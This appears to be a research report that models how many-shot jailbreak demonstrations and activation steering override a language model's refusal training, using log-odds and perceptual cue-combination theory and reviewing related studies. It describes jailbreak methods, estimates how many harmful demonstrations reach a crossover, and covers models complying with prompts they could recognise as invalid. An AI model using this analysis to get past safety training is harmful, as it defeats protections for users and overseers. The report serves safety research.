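# Predicting when in-context evidence overrides a language model's safety training

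## What does it mean for a prompt to override safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon. It mostly works on ordinary prompts, but less well when the prompt contains a lot of material that contradicts it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the standard example, many models answer a harmful question after seeing enough examples of an assistant answering others. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on the most widely used commercial models of the time. Researchers can produce similar reversals by altering a model's internal activity directly.

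If training makes a model more likely to refuse and each example in the prompt makes it less likely to, it might be possible to predict when the model will switch from refusing to complying by adding up the strengths of these influences. Psychologists model perception in a similar way, treating sight and touch as cues and the brain's estimate as a weighted sum of them. For a language model, the cues would be training, examples, instructions and changes to the model's internal activity. Whether such a sum accurately predicts a language model's behaviour is an empirical question.

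### Where a trained disposition comes from

A language model is a network of numerical weights that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives with more text of roughly the same kind.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses. Preference optimisation takes a preferred and a rejected response to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

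The Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish every stage of training, show roughly how much of training concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training, on more than five trillion tokens, and about nine days of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the recipe, puts the fine-tuning stage at 2.1 million examples and the preference stage at 150,000 pairs. Most of this data has little to do with safety. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies about 11,000 of the fine-tuning examples, while a single collection of ordinary chat supplies about 300,000.

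A trained disposition is a tendency that post-training has given a model, usually the refusal of harmful requests. It comes in degrees. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set, using another model to label each final answer safe or unsafe. Even before safety training, the base model answered only 39.0% of the requests unsafely, and the finished instruction-following model still answered 3.9% unsafely. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 3.0%, preference optimisation then raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase.

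### Learning from the prompt

A model can also pick up a behaviour from the text in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives a standard example, in which a prompt that lists English words with their French translations leads the model to translate the next English word into French. In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect ends once the examples are removed from the prompt. Training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

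Each example exchange in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to hundreds of them. Such prompts became practical only recently, as models became able to process longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the limit was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and had reached a million for some models a little over a year later. In the jailbreaking studies, the demonstrations show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the final request is the one being tested. Anil and colleagues got no harmful replies from Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations but got them consistently with 256.

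An override occurs somewhere between those two numbers, when context makes the model act against a trained disposition. The word refers to both the process and the point at which context begins to outweigh training. An override does not erase the training, since the same model, with the same weights, will refuse the same question when it is asked alone. Developers can't simply switch off in-context learning, because users rely on it to teach a model a format or a task by example.

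Steering produces the same behaviour without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a direction added to those activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers commonly derive one by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding a steering vector *d* to activations *v* gives *v* + *m*·*d*, where *m* sets the strength and a negative *m* makes the behaviour less likely. As with prompting, the model's weights stay fixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applied demonstrations and steering to the same models and the same questions, so the two can be compared on one scale.

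A dose-response curve (the term comes from pharmacology) plots the probability of a behaviour against the number of demonstrations or the strength of steering. The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the trained one.

### Odds, log-odds and the sigmoid

Bigelow and colleagues measured dose-response curves that stay low at first, then climb steeply and level off near the top. Changing the scale makes this shape much easier to work with.

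The odds of a behaviour are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, *p*/(1 − *p*). In this report, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, negative values mean the behaviour is less likely than not, and each tenfold rise in the odds adds 2.30 to the log-odds.

| Odds of the behaviour | Probability | Log-odds | Probability after a tenfold rise in the odds |
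|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1000 | 0.1% | −6.91 | 1.0% |
| 1:10 | 9.1% | −2.30 | 50% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0 | 90.9% |
| 10:1 | 90.9% | +2.30 | 99.0% |

Every row of the last column applies the same push. In the first row it raises the probability by less than one percentage point, in the second by 41. The function that turns log-odds *L* back into a probability is the sigmoid,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)),

and it has the S-shape just described. Its slope at any point is *p*(1 − *p*), which makes it about 250 times as steep at even odds as at odds of 1:1000.

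Log-odds also suit the problem because evidence adds on that scale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be under one hypothesis divided by how probable it would be under the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio.

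The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds of the behaviour before any demonstration. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes safety training as supplying a prior that favours the safe behaviour, and each harmful demonstration as adding evidence for the harmful one.

Invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a model starts at odds of 1:1000 and every demonstration doubles the odds, adding 0.69 to the log-odds each time. After five demonstrations the probability of the harmful behaviour is 3%, and a tester might well pass the model. After ten it is 51%, after fifteen 97%. The crossover point falls at about ten because 6.91 divided by 0.69 is about ten. The fifteenth demonstration was no more persuasive than the first; the apparent suddenness comes entirely from the sigmoid. (In real models later demonstrations add less than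 earlier ones, and the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted allows for this.)

The same conversion gives a rough size for the effect of training. Olmo 3's unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 3.9%, so post-training lowered the log-odds from −0.45 to −3.20. That is a drop of about 2.8 units, a little more than the 2.3 units in a tenfold change in odds. The estimate is rough because it comes from an average over many requests, and the odds on a single request may be far above or below that average.

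### Two ways to measure an override

The obvious way to measure an override is to count how often the model complies with harmful requests. A classifier, usually another language model, labels each response, and the share labeled compliant is the attack success rate. This rate measures the model's actual output, which is what people care about, but it depends on the classifier. Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier, while *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) relies mainly on LlamaGuard-3, a model built to flag unsafe text. Latif and colleagues, who ran several classifiers, caution that absolute rates from different ones are not interchangeable.

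The second method generates no text at all. The researcher fixes a harmful response in advance and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower means more likely. Anil and colleagues define it as an average over many prompts:

NLL = E[ −log P(*a\** | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *q\**) ].

The pairs *q*₁, *a*₁ to *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ are the *n* demonstrations, *q\** is the final question, *a\** is the harmful answer to it, and E is the average. A response with a probability of 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a negative log-likelihood of 6.9. When a yes-or-no behaviour is rare, its negative log-likelihood is almost exactly its log-odds with the sign reversed, so results on one scale carry over to the other.

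Counting harmful replies also fails when they are very rare. Suppose a batch of demonstrations raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The negative log-likelihood drops from 11.5 to 6.9, but a tester who samples 100 responses will still see no harmful ones about nine times in ten. Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities for their scaling curves because they can be used to measure change even while harmful replies are very rare.

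Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the same point about safety tests in general in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An output either shows the behaviour or does not, but the probability of the behaviour is continuous. They found that prompts which models nearly always refuse can still produce usable harmful instructions if sampled enough times. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a million such requests would produce about a thousand failures.

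Negative log-likelihood measures the probability of one exact wording, but a model can comply in many others. In the plots of Anil and colleagues, whole insulting replies have values of around 100, which means those exact replies are extremely improbable, although the model may still be likely to insult the user in other words. The change in the value as demonstrations are added is therefore more informative than the value itself. Ackerman and Panickssery average over tokens instead, and on one of their datasets they estimate that jailbroken replies begin to appear at about 1.0 per token, though the threshold may differ elsewhere. Bigelow and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by asking yes-or-no questions and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. All these methods require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Anil and colleagues had to leave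 Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison for this reason.

A success rate of zero can also come from filters outside the model. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), 256-shot prompts sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of 80 cases because OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could respond. The product as a whole resisted these prompts, but the result doesn't measure the strength of the model's own disposition.

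### What a short test can miss

A safety test at one prompt length measures one point on the dose-response curve that relates the number of demonstrations in the prompt to the model's behavior. If that point is on the flat part of the curve, the result looks reassuring whether the steep part begins at 20 demonstrations or at 2,000. A developer who could forecast the crossover point would know whether customers can send prompts long enough to reach it.

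Safety training can also weaken without a deliberate attack. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI has since claimed more than 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. In 2026 the company announced further gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, but still called recognizing risk that emerges only over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

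Lengthening a prompt can change how often a model refuses, even when the added text is random and demonstrates no behaviour. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started near 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate throughout. Researchers who add demonstrations and see refusals decline therefore have to rule out that the added length caused part of the decline. A rise in refusals is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its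 refusals.

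## What would a reliability-weighted cue model predict about override?

Research on perception uses two versions of the cue model. The first is for estimating a quantity, such as the direction a sound came from, and weights each cue by its reliability. The second is for choosing between two answers, and adds the cues' log-odds. The second fits override more directly, because refusing or complying is a choice between two answers, but the first shows the role of reliability more clearly.

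### Estimating a quantity

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, explained this illusion as a weighted average of sight and hearing. Observers saw a brief blob of light, heard a click, or got both together, and judged which of two such presentations was further left. One observer's error was about six degrees for clicks, and ranged from about one degree for the smallest blobs of light to about twenty for the largest and blurriest. When the light and the click came from different places, observers placed the event nearer the light if the blob was small and nearer the click if it was very large.

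Let *x*ᵢ be the reading from cue *i*, and σᵢ² its variance, which measures how widely such readings scatter. The cue's reliability is 1/σᵢ², and its weight is its share of the total reliability:

estimate = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²).

Light gets 97% of the weight when its error is one degree and sound's is six, but 8% when its own error rises to twenty degrees. This is called the Gaussian rule because it assumes that the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

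Suppose one cue gives a reading of 2 with a variance of 1, and another gives a reading of 10 with a variance of 4. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. If we add three more independent cues identical to the second, the four readings of 10 have a combined reliability of 1, equal to that of the first cue, and the estimate rises to 6. With sixteen such readings in total, it would be 8.4. Each extra cue moves the estimate less than the one before.

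The rule holds only if the cues' errors are independent. If the errors of the cues that read 10 are correlated at 0.5, four of them move the estimate only to 4.3, and adding more can't move it past 4.7. A prompt full of near-identical demonstrations may be closer to this case than to the independent one. Alais and Burr mention correlated noise between sight and hearing as one possible reason the benefit of combining the two was hard to establish in individual observers.

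The rule also requires calibration, meaning that the weights match the cues' actual variances. Alais and Burr tested this by measuring the variances with each sense alone and then predicting the combined judgements with no free parameters. Where sight and sound were about equally precise, the rule predicted that using both would improve precision by a factor of 1.414, and the average improvement over six observers was 1.425. But Alais and Burr also discuss an earlier experiment, by Battaglia and colleagues, in which vision dominated more than the rule predicts.

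A third assumption is that the cues are about the same thing. Alais and Burr asked their observers to imagine a ball hitting the screen, so that they would treat the light and the click as one event. It is much less obvious that a refusal learned in training and a series of compliant examples are estimates of the same quantity.

The Gaussian rule treats prior knowledge as one more cue. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) write this out for language models that estimate lengths and distances. The estimate is an average of the measured value and a prior value, each weighted by its reliability, so the prior gets more weight when the measurement is less reliable. *The 'Bayesian Brain'*, a set of lecture slides on perception, makes the same prediction. If the reading of 2 in the example above is the prior, its weight is 0.8 when the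 other reading has a variance of 4, and rises to 0.9 when that variance grows to 9.

### Choosing between two answers

*Banburismus and the Brain* (Gold and Shadlen, 2002) traces the log-odds version to Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. The codebreakers wanted to know whether two intercepted messages came from Enigma machines with the same settings, so they compared the messages letter by letter. A pair of letters would match about one time in 13 if the settings were the same and one time in 26 if they differed. Each match doubled the odds that the settings were the same, and each mismatch lowered them by 4%. The codebreakers added up the logarithms of these changes in the odds and stopped when the total crossed an upper or lower threshold.

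In the earlier example, where every demonstration doubled the odds, a model starting at 1:1000 reached even odds after about ten. If the total evidence instead grows only with the square root of the number of demonstrations *N*, the model reaches even odds when 0.69 × √*N* = 6.91, at about 100 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed to reach any given probability is squared. A 3% chance of the harmful behaviour, which took five demonstrations before, now takes 25, and a 97% chance takes 225 instead of 15.

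A strong prior also delays override for longer when evidence grows more slowly. With starting odds of one in a million, the crossover would come at 20 demonstrations if each counts in full, and at about 400 if the evidence grows with the square root of their number. Forecasting the crossover therefore requires knowing both the starting odds and how fast the evidence grows.

This version has no separate term for reliability. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, point out that an unreliable cue contributes weaker evidence in a choice between answers. Gold and Shadlen show that for Gaussian readings the evidence is inversely proportional to the variance, so doubling the typical error cuts the evidence from a given reading to a quarter.

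The two versions can behave very differently on the same data. Suppose the true value in the earlier example can only be 2 or 10, with even odds at the start. The single reading of 2 lowers the log-odds of the value being 10 by 32, and each independent reading of 10 raises them by 8.

| Number of cues reading 10 | Gaussian estimate | Log-odds that the value is 10 | Probability that the value is 10 |
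|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | −24 | nearly 0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 6.4 | +8 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.4 | +96 | nearly 100% |

The estimate moves by one unit between three and five cues, while the probability goes from almost zero to almost one. So evidence that a language model follows one version of the cue model doesn't necessarily show that it follows the other. A language model could average two noisy measurements of a line very well even if its decisions to refuse or comply don't follow a sum of log-odds.

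### Predicting two cues from each alone

Barua and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take both text and images, by giving them a passage and a picture that support different answers. Their simplest model makes two assumptions. Independence means that, given the answer, the text and the image are separate pieces of evidence. Calibration means that each shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. If both hold,

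log-odds with both = log-odds with text only + log-odds with image only − prior.

The prior is subtracted once because both single-cue measurements already include it, so adding them counts it twice. Barua and colleagues then relax the calibration assumption by fitting separate weights for text and image, which allows a model to consistently overuse one of them while the weighted evidence is still added together.

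The formula could be applied to override in the same way. Suppose a model's log-odds of complying with a harmful request are −7 with nothing added, −4 with some demonstrations and −5 with a steering vector. The prediction for both together is −4 − 5 + 7 = −2, a probability of 12%. The three measured probabilities are about 0.1%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so adding the percentage-point increases would predict only about 2.4%. A surprisingly large combined effect from two weak attacks doesn't by itself show that they interact, so researchers have to check for an interaction on the log-odds scale.

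### From perception to safety training

In a reliability-weighted cue model of override, safety training sets the prior and demonstrations supply the evidence, with examples of refusal counting against compliance. Steering adds a term that depends on the steering strength but not on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a model of this form.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) developed an early theory of this kind, treating a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Alignment training makes α small, and a prompt changes the weights again. They proved that, under their assumptions, if α is above zero, some prompt can make the model behave about as badly as the badly behaved component.

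The proof assumes that text typical of the bad component favours that component by more than some fixed amount per sentence on average. The square-root rule has no such minimum, since the first demonstration adds 0.69 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.035. The total still grows without limit, so the crossover eventually comes, though perhaps only in a prompt longer than the model's context window. Strong correlation between demonstrations could prevent the crossover. In the Gaussian example with correlated errors, the estimate could never pass 4.7, so it never reached the midpoint between 2 and 10. If evidence from demonstrations has a similar ceiling, no number of them would override a strong enough prior. The cue model alone doesn't establish whether such a ceiling exists, though the answer matters a great deal for how robust safety training can be.

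*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* deals with overlap by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar harmful demonstrations:

*L* = *L*₀ + Σ αᵢ − Σ βⱼ − Σ γᵢⱼ.

Here *L* is the final log-odds of the harmful mode, and *L*₀ is the prior. αᵢ and βⱼ are the evidence from individual harmful and benign demonstrations, and γᵢⱼ is the overlap between harmful demonstrations *i* and *j*. The formula can only be an approximation for short prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of demonstrations. If every pair overlapped equally, the overlap penalty would eventually outgrow the evidence, and the formula would predict that further harmful demonstrations make the model safer.

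Applying the perception model to safety training is an inference. Bigelow and colleagues and *Posterior Reweighting* present their models as Bayesian belief updating, and neither weights training and the prompt according to measured variances. Barua and colleagues draw the comparison with human perception, but for text and images. Training is also an unusual cue, because it isn't a measurement of anything and has no obvious variance. In the Gaussian version, a prior has both a position and a reliability, so it can be extreme but carry little weight. The log-odds version represents the prior with a single number, so "stronger" safety training can only mean a lower starting point, unless training also changes how much each demonstration counts.

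The cue model can predict override as long as the language model behaves as if it were adding log-odds, so a good fit would not show that the language model calculates with probabilities internally. Knill and Pouget (2004), in *The Bayesian brain*, discuss the hypothesis that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. But on a page reproduced in the lecture slides, they acknowledge that other schemes, such as a weighted sum of separate estimates, can perform just as well.

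### Predictions and what would count against them

A cue model with enough fitted weights can match almost any single curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. A much better test is to measure each cue alone and predict their combined effect, as Alais and Burr did, or to fit the model to part of the data and predict the rest. Five predictions can be tested in one of these ways.

**Sigmoid curves.** As evidence accumulates, the log-odds of override should follow a straight line and the probability an S-curve. If later demonstrations add less evidence, the log-odds line will bend when plotted against the number of demonstrations. The S-curve may also level off below 100%, since *Posterior Reweighting* allows a model in its harmful mode to produce some safe answers. A jump in the log-odds at a threshold would count against the prediction, as would a fall while harmful demonstrations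 accumulate. However, averaging over many questions can hide jumps, because the average could still be a smooth S-curve if every question flipped abruptly after its own number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages, so a close fit there doesn't show that individual questions follow the same curve.

Cues should have additive effects, so a given change in one cue should shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other cues are. Plotted as log-odds, the curves for different steering strengths should be parallel. Barua and colleagues test additivity for text and images by including a term that multiplies the two cues' evidence. If that term substantially improved the predictions, the effects would not be additive. The researchers also try a rule that uses only the more confident cue, because it could produce a similar shift as one cue gets worse. Both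 checks would work equally well for demonstrations and steering.

If the model weights cues by reliability, a demonstration should count in proportion to how well it distinguishes safe behaviour from harmful behaviour. An answer that a safe assistant and a harmful one would be equally likely to give is no evidence of either, however many times it appears. If such demonstrations moved the model as much as clearly harmful ones, that would count against the reliability account, and copying the format of the prompt would be a better explanation. In ordinary estimation tasks, Ma and colleagues test for the corresponding change in the prior by, for example, blurring an image and checking whether the prior's weight goes up. They count only the direction of the change, because its size also depends on how accurately the model perceives the image.

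**The order of demonstrations should not matter.** The model adds up the evidence from each demonstration, so rearranging a fixed set should leave the log-odds unchanged. If harmful demonstrations consistently had more effect when placed last, that would contradict this prediction, but it would not refute Bayesian accounts in general. The full formula in *Posterior Reweighting* evaluates each demonstration given the ones before it, so the same example can carry different evidence in different positions unless the demonstrations are independent.

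A reliability-weighted cue model predicts that framing, such as a role-play instruction, a claim of authority or a warning, acts as one more cue that shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. Framing would move the crossover point without changing how much each demonstration shifts the log-odds. If a role-play instruction adds 2.3 to the log-odds with no demonstrations in the prompt, it should also add 2.3 with fifty. If the instruction instead doubled the effect of every demonstration, or worked only when demonstrations were present, a researcher could not predict the combined effect of instruction and demonstrations by measuring each separately.

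## Do language models weigh evidence by its reliability in ordinary tasks?

No one knows the correct log-odds of refusing a given request, so a study of refusals can't show whether a model gives its training and its prompt the right weights. Researchers have tested language models on many simpler tasks in which they can tell how the evidence should affect the answer. An experimenter who blurs a picture knows that it has become less informative, and one who shows a model 64 coin flips can calculate how far 16 more should move its estimate. These tasks concern facts or perception, so they can show how models weigh ordinary evidence but not whether models treat safety training the same way.

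### Pictures and text that disagree

Ma and colleagues gave nine models tasks such as locating a marker on a line or estimating the straight-line distance between the two ends of a maze path. The models received a picture, a text version, or both. The researchers used the models' errors with each format alone to determine the ideal weights for combining the two. When they blurred the pictures in a task about the lengths of two lines, many models relied on the pictures less, as the reliability rule requires.

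Accurate models did not always combine the cues well. GPT-5 Mini solved the maze task almost perfectly from text but much less well from pictures. When it had both, it should have nearly ignored the picture, but it gave the picture too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than a reliability-weighted average of its separate answers would have, which suggests that it combined the cues non-linearly.

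In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) varied the reliability of both the picture and the text, whereas Ma and colleagues degraded only the pictures. They showed six models a blurry mark on a ruled line, along with a sentence that gave the mark's position as anything from an exact value to a wide range. All six gave the picture more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer's would have. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the picture may therefore copy the position from the sentence in most trials and read it from the picture in the rest, in which case the weighted average would describe its mean answer well but hardly any of its individual answers.

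These estimation tasks test the Gaussian rule, while Barua and colleagues tested the log-odds version on 2,765 conflicts between a passage and a picture, in which neither answer counted as correct. They damaged some of the inputs, replacing random words in passages and blurring pictures. They fitted the weights for text and pictures using only cases where at most one of the two was damaged. They then predicted the models' preferences in new examples where both were damaged.

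The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation in the log-odds for three of the four models, and 69% for Gemma3-4B. Allowing text and picture to interact increased the explained variation by at most 0.1 percentage points. Predictions based only on the more confident source were much worse, as were predictions that added the evidence without fitted weights. The same weights predicted the effects of other kinds of damage, such as blacking out part of the picture, almost as well as weights fitted to those cases. The effects of the two cues were therefore close to additive, but the models did not weight them as a calibrated observer would.

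| Model | Weight on text divided by weight on pictures | Strength of text evidence divided by strength of picture evidence, undamaged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The ranges cover three sets of questions, and Qwen3.5-4B weighted pictures more heavily than text in all three. Its answers still followed the text on questions about real-world scenes, because the passages supplied almost three times as much evidence as the pictures. Earlier researchers had described some of these models as having a "blind faith in text", but Barua and colleagues attribute much of that behaviour to stronger evidence in the text. A high jailbreak success rate could likewise come from either persuasive demonstrations or a model that gives any demonstration a lot of weight.

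Training can also determine whether a model uses a cue at all. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a system that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, by replacing the instruction with one for a different task. In scenes that allowed ten goals, the system carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always predicted the goal during training, it did so at most 1% of the time, although the instructions were just as clear. A second system, trained differently, followed the new instruction in 28% of those cases and completed neither task in 42%.

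### How much a model's own answer counts

Kawada and Kellis studied what happens when a model already leans towards one answer and the prompt proposes another. Suppose a model is working out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), they first measured the probability of each answer without any report and then measured it again with the report in the prompt. They describe the change with the formula

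log-odds after = (1 + *a*) × log-odds before + φ.

The log-odds compare the reported answer with the correct one, φ is the push from the report, and 1 + *a* is the prior weight. Bayes' rule requires a prior weight of 1, because new evidence should add to the earlier log-odds without shrinking them. Kawada and Kellis measured a weight between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models doing arithmetic, and below 1 in every other subject where they measured it, including word problems, logic and physics.

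If a model favours the correct answer by 20 to 1, the log-odds of the wrong answer are −3.0. A report that adds 2 to the log-odds should raise the wrong answer's probability to 27%. With a prior weight of 0.4, the −3.0 shrinks to −1.2, and the same report raises the probability to 69%.

A low prior weight may not always be a fault. Kawada and Kellis compared the correct answer with each model's most common wrong answer, and the wrong answer was initially more probable on 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model. A model with such poor starting odds could become more accurate by discounting them, whereas the Bayesian benchmark gives them full weight.

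Barua and colleagues found less discounting. When they let the weight on the prior vary, it stayed close to 1 in three of their four models and fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B. However, the two kinds of prior differ, because a model asked about a picture it hasn't seen can do little more than guess, while a model given an arithmetic problem can try to solve it.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured a third kind of prior, the tendency to predict common words when there is little other information. They found that a single direction in the model's final activations represents word frequency, and that its strength acts as an exponent on the frequencies, so 1 means full use of the prior and 0 means none. The exponent fell as a coherent passage continued, stayed high when they shuffled the passage, and jumped back up when they inserted an unrelated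 article. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the exponent would stay at 1 and the growing evidence would outweigh the prior.

Kawada and Kellis also gave models two reports in a row. When both supported the same answer, the second added less than the first, and later reports counted for more than earlier ones. An exact repeat of a report added very little. In their formula, each report shrinks the log-odds left by the previous one, so the original log-odds have a weight of (1 + *a*)ⁿ after *n* reports. If that weight were 0.4 after one report, it would be about 0.06 after three. With two reports, seven of the nine models discounted less than the formula predicted and two discounted more, so the formula may be less accurate for longer sequences.

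### Knowing that a source is unreliable

The weight that models gave their own earlier odds (the prior weight) depended on where the report came from. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 when the report appeared as the output of a tool, and from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the same number. For Gemma-4-E4B, it was zero with a tool and 0.60 with a user. All nine models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe" it was the answer.

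Trusting a calculator over a person's opinion makes sense for arithmetic. But the models responded to a claim about the source, and anyone who can write in the prompt can make that claim.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models took account of a source's stated reliability. The source reported the probability that a coin would land heads, and the prompt said that its past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A Bayesian observer should move less towards the less reliable source's figure, and abandon it sooner when coin flips contradict it. If inaccurate reports carry no information about the coin, the observer should move only 55% of the way from one-half to that figure. Llama-3.1-8B did neither of these things, and the only model that did both, Qwen3-32B, still moved 82% of the way towards the less reliable source's figure.

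*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found a related problem in two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of a set of science questions correctly without help, 84% with a proper explanation, and 85% with an explanation that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. Its stated confidence was lower with explanations based on a guess or vague memory than with proper ones (84% against 94%), but it used the answers just as readily.

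The gap between judging evidence and using it was even larger in Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed conditions that a set of true-or-false values had to satisfy. Finding such a set is hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. Kawada and Kellis showed twelve models proposals that broke at least one condition, and every model gave them as its own answer in 93% to 100% of trials. In separate prompts that asked whether a proposal was correct and let the models work through it first, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the same proposals, and Qwen3-32B rejected all of them. The models still gave 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected as their own answers, with Qwen3-32B at 100%.

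The verdicts came from separate prompts, so the models weren't contradicting something they had written in the same conversation. Some of the rejections could also reflect a habit of answering "invalid". Kawada and Kellis checked for this by testing the models on individual conditions, and eleven of them scored between 67% and 100% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. So most of the models could do the checking, at least in part, but didn't use that ability when answering.

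Writing out more reasoning sometimes helped models avoid adopting wrong answers. On physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and the share of wrong answers it adopted fell from 45% in the third of trials with the least reasoning to 21% in the third with the most. If refusals work similarly, a model might identify a prompt as a jailbreak when asked, yet still comply with it.

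### The dispute over Bayesian updating

Many researchers describe in-context learning as approximately Bayesian. Coin flips are a good test of this because the right answer is known. After *k* heads in *n* flips, an observer who initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely should give the next flip a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of heads.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models, all of which initially favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different figure. A list of actual flips moved the predictions much more. The researchers then used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fully match the models' predictions, but a version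 that gives less weight to older flips came close. Before each new flip, this version multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails, including those that represent the prior, by a number γ slightly below 1. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their errors come from a poor prior.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a stricter test, which checks for the martingale property. For example, a model that has seen the results for 50 patients in a drug trial can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first generate results for several more patients and then predict. The generated results contain no new information, so on average the two predictions should agree. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.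 The predictions agreed when the models generated short sequences, but in some settings they drifted as the sequences grew longer. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way Bayesian uncertainty should.

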